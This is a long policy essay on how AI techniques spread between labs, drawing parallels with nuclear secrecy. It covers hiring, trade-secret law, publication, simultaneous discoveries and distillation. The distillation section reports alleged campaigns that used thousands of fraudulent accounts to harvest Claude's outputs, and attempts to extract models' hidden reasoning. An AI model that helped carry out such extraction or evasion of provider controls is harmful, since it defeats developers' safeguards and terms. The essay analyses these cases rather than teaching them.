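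Secrecy also seems to have worked, since new technical terms from the titles of the secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war was over. Gross did not measure whether this set foreign rivals back, and left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after 1945. The study shows that hiding an invention can reduce later work on it at home for years. A state with a monopoly on bombs could accept that loss more easily than an AI company whose domestic competitors keep advancing.

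### Why AI companies cannot hold on to their staff

Most leading American AI companies are in California, where nearly all non-compete agreements have been unenforceable since 1872. In these agreements, employees promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. Since 2024, non-competes signed in other states have also been unenforceable in California.

Employers have more freedom in some other places. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain. DeepMind kept paying them while they waited. Some AI techniques could stop being useful within six months, so non-competes may be an effective way to protect a lead for a company that can afford them.

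Departing staff have founded several of the main American competitors. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By February 2026, half of the 12 founders of Elon Musk's company xAI had left, less than three years after starting it.

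SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's figure means that about 18 per cent leave each year (0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67). These figures cover staff in general, and the few researchers who know the most valuable techniques may leave at a different rate.

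A rough calculation shows how quickly ordinary turnover can threaten a secret. Let *N* be the number of people who know a technique and *r* the share of them who join a rival each year. If they decide independently, the average wait until the first one goes is

12 / (*N* × *r*) months.

Suppose a third of the 18 per cent who leave each year join a rival, so *r* is 0.06. If 20 people know the technique, the first will leave for a rival after ten months on average. If 100 people know it, the average falls to two months. These figures show why it is hard to keep a method secret once much of a company uses it. They are not forecasts of how long a technique will stay secret, because the person who leaves may not reveal it.

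The nuclear programme also faced a greater risk of leaks as more people learned its secrets. *Security Classification of Information* estimates this risk by multiplying the number of people who know a secret by several other factors, such as how often they communicate. For careless conversations between colleagues, the risk seems to grow with the square of the number of people, because each can talk to all the others. But hardly anyone in the bomb programme had a legal way to take its secrets to another employer. Even so, the four known Soviet spies among the more than 2,000 people at Los Alamos were enough to give away the design.

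AI companies have begun to compartmentalize too. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues the company had approved to know about it. Compartmentalizing can reduce *N* for a while, but it becomes harder to sustain when many teams need the technique for their own models.

### What hiring can buy

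Meta's hiring in 2025 was the clearest test of whether a company can return to the frontier by hiring researchers. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April, Meta set up a new laboratory and in June hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's early reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao, who became the laboratory's chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed that such offers were typical.

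In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, which the new staff had built in less than a year. In independent tests it came close behind the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a much better position than Llama 4 had held. Meta also spent heavily on chips and changed much of its management during that time, so the hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement. But Llama 4 had failed despite Meta's chips, so the company had probably been shorter of skilled people than of chips.

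### What a researcher may legally take

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as its owner makes a reasonable effort to keep it secret. It does not cover an employee's general skill and experience. A researcher who has learned at one company how to spot a failing training run can use that judgement at a competitor, but cannot legally use the first company's exact recipe for training data there, even from memory.

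| What the person has | Nuclear weapons scientist under the 1946 Act | AI researcher in California |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | Free to use it, but not to build weapons for anyone except the government | Free to use it for any employer |
| A secret method, remembered | Disclosure is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will help another country | The old employer can sue over its use or disclosure |
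| Copied documents | Passing them to another country is a crime | The old employer can sue, and the government may prosecute |
| A new idea after leaving | Restricted Data if it concerns weapons | Normally free to develop it for the new employer |

The law on remembered secrets is hard to enforce. A former employer may never learn that a researcher steered a new team away from an experiment that had failed elsewhere. Even if it does, it must show that the advice came from a specific secret and not from good judgement. Federal law also prevents courts from barring people from a new job merely because of what they know.

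Disputes over copied files are easier to bring to court. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had described what its former employees did but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to file a new complaint. Hiring a competitor's staff, even several at once, is not in itself illegal.

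Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole information about the chips, networks and software of the company's AI data centres. Starting in May 2022, he copied text from internal files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he was also working with Chinese technology companies and founded one of his own. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which carry up to 15 years in prison each, and seven of trade-secret theft, which carry up to ten.

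Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after they began. The uploaded material was much too detailed for an engineer to memorise, so it was the sort of secret that computer security and criminal law can best protect. Taking a compact idea for training a model might have left no uploads to find, so prosecution is least useful against the techniques that spread most easily.

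### Movement between the United States and China

Far fewer people move between leading American and Chinese developers than between American ones, but some who do are very senior researchers. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent, which named him chief scientist that December.

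Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed there. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the country in 2025. This limits how much American experience Chinese developers can gain by hiring. It also means China has trained many of the people behind American models.

DeepSeek did not depend on staff returning from abroad. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often a university, where they could have learned to do research without seeing any company's secrets.

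China has started to restrict travel by people it considers important. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, China stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

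These measures resemble the nuclear regime more closely than anything American AI companies can do to their own employees, although some people have proposed security clearances for AI staff. The measures can slow the flow of Chinese techniques and talent to the United States, but they do much less to slow Chinese developers, who can still read foreign research and study foreign products at home. The measures may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

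### Whether mobility explains the lags

Mobility explains the short lags between American companies better than it explains those between the United States and China. American developers regularly hire people who have trained their competitors' models, and Meta's recovery suggests how much those people can contribute. But the companies also have similar chips and read the same research, so they would probably stay fairly close even if nobody changed jobs.

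The spread of reasoning models suggests that hiring was not the main route. American companies could hire from OpenAI much more easily than Chinese ones could, but two Chinese companies were the first to follow o1 with reasoning models of their own. DeepSeek released a preview after 69 days and Alibaba after 77, while Google took 98, xAI 158 and Anthropic 165. Some of the American companies may have had working versions earlier and chosen to wait, so the order of release is not necessarily the order in which they learned the technique. Still, DeepSeek and Alibaba managed without a steady supply of former OpenAI staff.

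The performance gap between American and Chinese models also narrowed quickly without much movement of people. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that it fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. Senior researchers such as Wu and Yao joined their Chinese employers too late to account for much of that. Former employees can still save a developer that is behind months of practice in training very large models, and Chinese developers would probably gain from hiring more of them. But these developers have evidently learned most techniques in other ways. If American companies could stop their staff from joining competitors, they would probably slow one another down more than they slowed China.

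## Published research and independent discovery

DeepSeek and Alibaba released reasoning models within 11 weeks of OpenAI's o1, without a steady supply of former OpenAI staff. A lab that has no contact with the leader can read published research that comes close to the secret technique, or discover the technique independently. Either effort is easier to justify once another lab has shown that the technique works.

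### How physicists stopped publishing

The science behind the atomic bomb began as open research. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that uranium produced barium when they bombarded it with neutrons, and a few weeks later Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. The news reached the United States before their explanation was in print. By the end of January, laboratories in New York, Washington and California had repeated the experiment, which needed only a neutron source, some uranium and a common instrument. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission that year.

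A voluntary ban on publishing fission research could not work while one capable group refused to join. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, who saw the danger of publishing, asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to withhold any results on whether fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, reporting in April an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

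In 1940, the American physicist Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publishing any that might have military value. The *Physical Review* still published the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, that June. The first papers on plutonium, written in early 1941, did not appear until 1946.

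Withholding papers from publication failed to contain the most important idea of 1940. That spring, Louis Turner at Princeton realised that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, and he held back his paper at Szilard's request. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same idea in Berlin by July, as did Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge by the end of the year. All four worked from the same published physics.

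Szilard probably achieved more by persuading Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested less pure graphite and measured much higher absorption. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Secrecy was not the only reason for this choice, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the army might not have paid for purer graphite anyway. But a follower can easily get a difficult measurement wrong, and a published American figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake.

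### What Soviet physicists learned from print and from silence

Soon after the war began, and before physicists stopped publishing fission research, Rudolf Peierls published a method for calculating a bomb's critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that will sustain a chain reaction. He had wondered whether he should publish it. He and Otto Frisch then applied the method to pure uranium-235 and found that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tonnes, but they kept that result secret.

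David Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton also used Peierls's published paper for their calculation. They got ten kilograms in 1941, but the German invasion kept them from publishing the result. The secret British report of that July put the figure at 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. The estimates are close partly because both teams started from Peierls's method.

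Published research helps followers only if they ask the right question about it. German physicists could read the same paper, but Werner Heisenberg was still unclear about the critical mass in August 1945.

Soviet physicists also learned from the absence of published research. In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, and reported it in the *Physical Review*. In early 1942, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to look for responses from foreign scientists. He found none, and no new papers on fission from the Americans who had been writing about it. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April.

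Flyorov could infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but he could not learn from it how to build a bomb. In the earlier formula, the silence could shorten the delay before starting (S) but not the time spent learning the method (K).

Flyorov's letter was at most one of several prompts for the Soviet bomb project. By Holloway's account, the British report had reached Moscow in October 1941 with far more detail than Flyorov could offer, and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after hearing of German work on a bomb.

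### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Hiroshima had a much larger effect. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov had asked Stalin for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, which Holloway regards as a modest expansion. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a crash programme. He had already known from his spies that the Americans were about to test a bomb, but Hiroshima showed him what it could do to a city and to the balance of power.

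Knowing that something is possible can also help scientists directly. The British were holding Heisenberg and other German physicists in a bugged country house when news of the Hiroshima bombing came. Heisenberg at first doubted that the weapon was atomic, and that evening he greatly overestimated the material it needed. Eight days later he gave the other prisoners a lecture in which his estimate of the critical mass was roughly correct. He had no new documents apart from news reports, but he now knew that his old answer had to be wrong.

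The US War Department released an official account of the atomic bomb project, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth and later known as the Smyth Report, less than a week after Hiroshima. It described the size of the project and showed that several ways of enriching uranium had worked, as had making plutonium in graphite reactors. It left out implosion, the metallurgy of plutonium and most details of the plants. By early 1946 the Soviet Union had printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

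General Groves supported publication despite his strict views on secrecy. The project had employed tens of thousands of people, and reporters were already looking for them. Groves wanted a clear line between what these workers could and could not discuss. Other supporters argued that citizens of a democracy needed to understand the bomb, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn the contents anyway. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, worried about helping the Russians but eventually agreed. Some later members of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the release had been a serious breach of security.

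Much of the dispute is about what the report added to the stolen documents. Soviet intelligence already had the report's main facts and far more detail, although Groves did not know that. But Kurchatov could not show the stolen papers to most of his colleagues, whereas anyone could read the Smyth Report. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin describes the report as a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project.

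The critics had a reasonable case, because the report covered production, the stage that delayed the Soviet bomb, and could steer engineers away from dead ends. But it probably saved the Soviet Union months at most. The Soviet Union pursued several production routes anyway, and it spent much of its time finding uranium and repairing its reactor, which the report could not help with.

Censoring a text after its release can draw attention to what was removed. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that fission products can poison a reactor by absorbing neutrons. A later edition omitted this, but the Soviet translators noticed and restored the passage.

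### How DeepSeek matched o1

The reasoning models of 2024 followed a similar course. Public research came first, then a demonstration, then a short search by other developers for a way to reproduce it. When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, published research already described most of the techniques needed to build such a model.

| Part of the technique | Where a follower could learn it | Date |
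|---|---|---|
| Models answer better when they write out their steps | A paper by Google researchers | January 2022 |
| A model can improve by training on its own correct solutions | A paper from Stanford and Google | March 2022 |
| A cheap form of reinforcement learning works for mathematics | DeepSeek's own research | February 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning keeps improving reasoning as compute grows | OpenAI's announcement of o1 | September 2024 |
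| Scoring only the final answer is enough | Followers' own experiments | By January 2025 |

DeepSeek had published its method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, seven months before o1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training process compares each answer's score with the average for the group:

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r*ᵢ* is the score of answer *i*, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's scores. A*ᵢ* sets how strongly training makes answers like answer *i* more likely, or less likely if A*ᵢ* is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A*ᵢ* is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Common earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how well the first would do. DeepSeek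 used the group average instead, which saved a lot of memory and compute.

In that first study, the method raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. The gain was useful but gave little reason to expect anything like o1. OpenAI then reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

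The announcement also gave other researchers an idea of where to look. OpenAI named reinforcement learning and published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer, along with a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It did not publish the training method. Ordinary users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the rest.

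Followers still had to find out how to score the reasoning. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI was grading each step separately or searching through a tree of possible solutions. DeepSeek tried both and later reported that neither had worked well for it. A simpler method worked. DeepSeek took its large V3 model straight after pretraining, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model began to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes without being shown how. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

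That version's output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this with carefully chosen examples and further rounds of training, and released the result as R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the exam, against 79.2 per cent for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December.

DeepSeek must have learned the main idea by the time it released its preview model in November, and it may have been working on something similar before September. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because o1 hid most of its reasoning.

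Better evidence for independent discovery came from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. On the same day as R1, it announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained with much the same recipe, also without tree search or step-by-step grading. Both companies were following o1, but neither had seen the other's results. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning worked, the secret part of the method was simple enough for two rivals to find within about four months.

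### What developers still publish

Leading American developers used to publish much more detail about their work. Google did so in its transformer paper, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and how much of its training data came from each source. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

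Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers changed some of the questions. American companies still publish a great deal about safety and about what their models can do, but they have mostly stopped explaining how they train their best models.

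Chinese developers have disclosed much more about training. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail, released the weights of both V3 and R1, and listed its failed experiments in the R1 paper. It later published a longer account of R1 in *Nature*. Moonshot and Alibaba have also published long technical reports. But these companies do not release their training data or all their code, and Alibaba kept the weights of its largest Qwen3 model private.

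American developers can read about Chinese techniques while revealing few of their own, which should help them stay ahead. Chinese developers gain other things from openness, including users, recruits and improvements that outsiders make to their models. Their papers also help every other developer trying to catch up, so a technique that one Chinese company works out soon reaches the rest.

### What openness does to the pace

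Programming contests offer a cleaner test of how much publication speeds up progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 19 contests in which people submitted almost 46,000 programs for very hard computing problems. Everyone could see and copy the best program in the earlier contests, but the organisers of later ones kept programs hidden for the first two days. Periods when programs were visible produced about 2.3 times as many new records as periods of the same length when they were hidden.

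Yin and Wang explain the difference with a model in which each attempt is either a completely new solution or a small improvement to the best existing one. Small improvements are easier, but only people who can see the best solution can make them. When solutions are secret, the record holder's chance of setting another record falls roughly as 1/ln *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, while everyone else's chance falls as 1/*n*. Between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, the record holder's chance falls by half, and everyone else's falls to a hundredth of what it was. Data-science competitions showed a similar divide.

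Secrecy therefore slowed progress as a whole but increased the leader's advantage. Yin and Wang expect the same pattern among AI developers. The direction is plausible, but the figure of 2.3 does not apply directly to AI. It counts records of any size, so many may have been tiny changes to someone else's program. Contestants could also run a copied program immediately, whereas an AI developer that reads about a rival's technique has to fit it into its own training system. AI developers also reveal more than contestants do in a closed contest, because rivals can use their products.

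### When rivals find the same thing at once

Independent discovery is common in science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. More searchers make it more likely. Suppose a rival would take *T* months on average to find a technique alone, with the same chance of success each month. If *m* rivals search separately, the first will succeed after an average of

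*T* / *m* months.

If five rivals would each take an average of 15 months to discover a technique independently, the leader can expect to be the only one with it for three months. Real rivals read the same papers, so their discoveries tend to come closer together than this estimate implies.

AI has produced some striking examples in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood since 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT: given a long list of conditions on *n* on-off switches, each involving three switches, decide whether any setting satisfies them all. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number δ above zero. Both companies' papers describe a method that needs only

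2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below the limit for any fixed δ.

The discoveries were even closer together than the announcements. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) dates its core algorithm to 16 October and states that an internal Claude model found it without human input. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented the result alongside discoveries in mathematics and physics.

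Anthropic calls the two results independent and concurrent, and there is no evidence that either company copied the other. But outsiders depend on the companies for the dates, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for two unconnected searches to produce the same formula on the same day. A shared starting point could explain the formula, since Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, some from 2024 and 2026, and two systems that build on the same mathematics may well reach the same limit. That would not explain the date. A rumour might, if it led both companies to try the problem in the same week, but no one has shown that this happened.

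A rumour started an earlier race. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Sam Altman said the company began the effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The solution took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to the headline of The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

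The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Quanta Magazine reported that they announced solutions to several closely related problems 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Both teams relied heavily on the published work of the mathematician Diego Córdoba. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs, and Altman said the approaches appeared different. The pair had used OpenAI's models among others, and OpenAI told Axios it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

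OpenAI's work was not fully independent, even if it borrowed nothing from the other proof, because the rumour prompted OpenAI to try and both teams built on Córdoba's papers. Flyorov had also inferred from thin evidence that a rival was making progress, but the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until seven years later. OpenAI needed less than four days because it did not have to wait for material and could run thousands of agents at once.

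Rivals can even use the same AI model. In July 2026 two teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*. They took different approaches. Prabhanjan Ananth, a member of one team, told Scientific American that researchers now first check whether GPT can solve an open problem. If researchers send the same questions to the same model, they are likely to get answers at about the same time.

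### Whether AI will shorten knowledge lags further

These cases suggest that AI can reduce the search for an idea from months to days, at least when rivals have equally good models and can check the answer easily. A computer can verify a mathematical proof step by step, but a developer has to train models to check a training technique, and still needs chips to do so. In the earlier hypothetical example, a follower needs 40 experiments to reconstruct a technique and can run ten a month. The work still takes four months if an AI assistant only writes the code faster, but it takes one month if the assistant chooses experiments so well that ten are enough.

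Followers may not have AI assistants as good as the leader's. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with internal models that no one else could use. A developer whose best model is six months older may take longer to rediscover what the leader found with its model, so its lag in knowledge would depend partly on its lag in capability. The leader can also use its models to find the next technique sooner, so followers could learn each technique faster than before and still be just as far behind in capability.

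The gap in research ability is smaller if followers can rent the leader's models. The two cryptography teams had no special access to OpenAI and solved their problem with a model it sold to the public.

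## Commercial access to AI models

AI developers make their money by selling access to their models. In most countries, anyone with an account can query a leading model repeatedly and use it to help design another. A rival's staff can do the same unless the seller recognises and blocks them. Soviet physicists had no comparable access to American atomic bombs, because the United States never sold them.

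Rivals can study how a model behaves, which is how they learned that OpenAI's o1 worked through problems at length. They can also use the model in their own research. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write and improve its own software. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

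### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to produce the same text. For each answer, training reduces the sum

−Σ log q(y*ₜ* | x, y₁ … y*ₜ*₋₁)

Here x is the question, y*ₜ* is the next token (a word or part of one) of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigned to that token given all the preceding text. A token with a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22. With enough examples, the student starts to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

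Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that a company doing this can also train the smaller model on the larger one's internal calculations. Outsiders usually have only the text that the larger model produces.

Worked solutions are especially useful because they prepare a student for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method for R1 compares the scores of several answers to the same problem, so a model learns nothing if every answer is wrong. Suppose a student solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts then has a 0.8 per cent chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.999⁸). If imitating the teacher raises the student's success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 57 per cent (1 − 0.9⁸), and the student can keep improving through its own practice.

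A teacher model can also grade a student model's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that grading takes a very capable model when no simple program can check the answer. One example is judging whether a student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features.

The teacher's answers do not give a developer the teacher's training method or the chips to train a student. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made the point about chips in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." But the answers are more like finished dishes than a recipe, because a developer can train a student to reproduce them without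 learning how the teacher was trained.

Distillation can therefore shorten the capability lag without shortening the knowledge lag. Britain in 1945 had the opposite problem, since its scientists knew how to design a bomb but had no plutonium. Distillation also saves the follower some compute, because the seller's chips generate the training examples, but the follower still has to do its own training run. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that DeepSeek's V4 came out much later than planned because the company first tried to train it on Huawei chips, failed, and had to return to Nvidia's.

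### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total at more than 16 million exchanges. In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, it accused Alibaba of collecting answers on a larger scale. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day.

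| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
| Alibaba | About 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, combined these accusations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It counted at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. All the figures come from Anthropic, as SCSP points out, so the report adds no independent evidence.

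Anthropic's case against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic says it detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their services in some of the cases, but outsiders can't examine the account records.

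The volumes are large for the later stages of training but small for pretraining. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even the top of that range is less than 3 per cent of the pretraining data. Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples used to train R1 came to only 6.4 billion tokens.

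CNAS overstates the case when it says that each company's share would exceed R1's examples by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company about eight to 21 times as much as R1's set, and the split was far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length, which is less than R1's set. MiniMax's share would be 18 to 49 times as large as R1's set, so on these figures distillation could have mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek.

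On 30 September 2026, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts since early July to extract the reasoning that its models keep hidden from users. The company linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the activity could have contributed very little to that model, though it could have helped with a later one.

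In September the American agencies went further than the companies, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies based the word "core" on the scale and sophistication of the activity. This shows that the six developers wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models.

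Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may be referring to later updates, but then the list does little to explain how R1 first matched o1. GPT-4o, also on the list, is old enough to have contributed.

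### What Beijing says in reply

In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. However, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, defended the legitimate use of distillation to make smaller and more efficient models.

China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to depend on copying.

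The argument from timing is weak because distillation mostly helps with the last stages of training. A developer that has already pretrained its model can then train it on a rival's answers, and MiniMax allegedly began collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release.

The ministry is right that American developers learn from Chinese models too. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent. The main difference is that Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China.

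### How much of the lag distillation explains

In the podcast, recorded in the summer of 2026, Chhabra said American developers were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could be around 18 months ahead without distillation. On those figures, distillation saves Chinese developers nine to 12 months.

Chhabra did not say how he arrived at 18 months, and nobody has the data to measure the figure directly. According to CNAS, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. This would require the developer's private training data and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

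Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls on chips. In a February post, it argued that people were wrongly treating rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls had failed. The controls look more effective if distillation explains more of that progress. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, and Anthropic can see account records that its critics can't. But OpenAI, which has similar commercial interests, was more cautious. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told the same podcast that the lead was about six months and that Chinese developers would have very capable models even without distillation.

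Release dates suggest that the estimate is too high. A developer 18 months behind in July 2026 would have been level with the best American models of January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, and it roughly matched o1 in mathematics. If Chhabra is right, China's best model in July 2026 would have been hardly better than R1 without distillation.

Chhabra's estimate of 18 months would be more plausible if R1 depended on distillation, as the agencies allege, or if it was weaker than o1 at other kinds of work. It would also be more plausible if he was counting from when American developers finish their models rather than when they release them. He gave no evidence for any of these possibilities.

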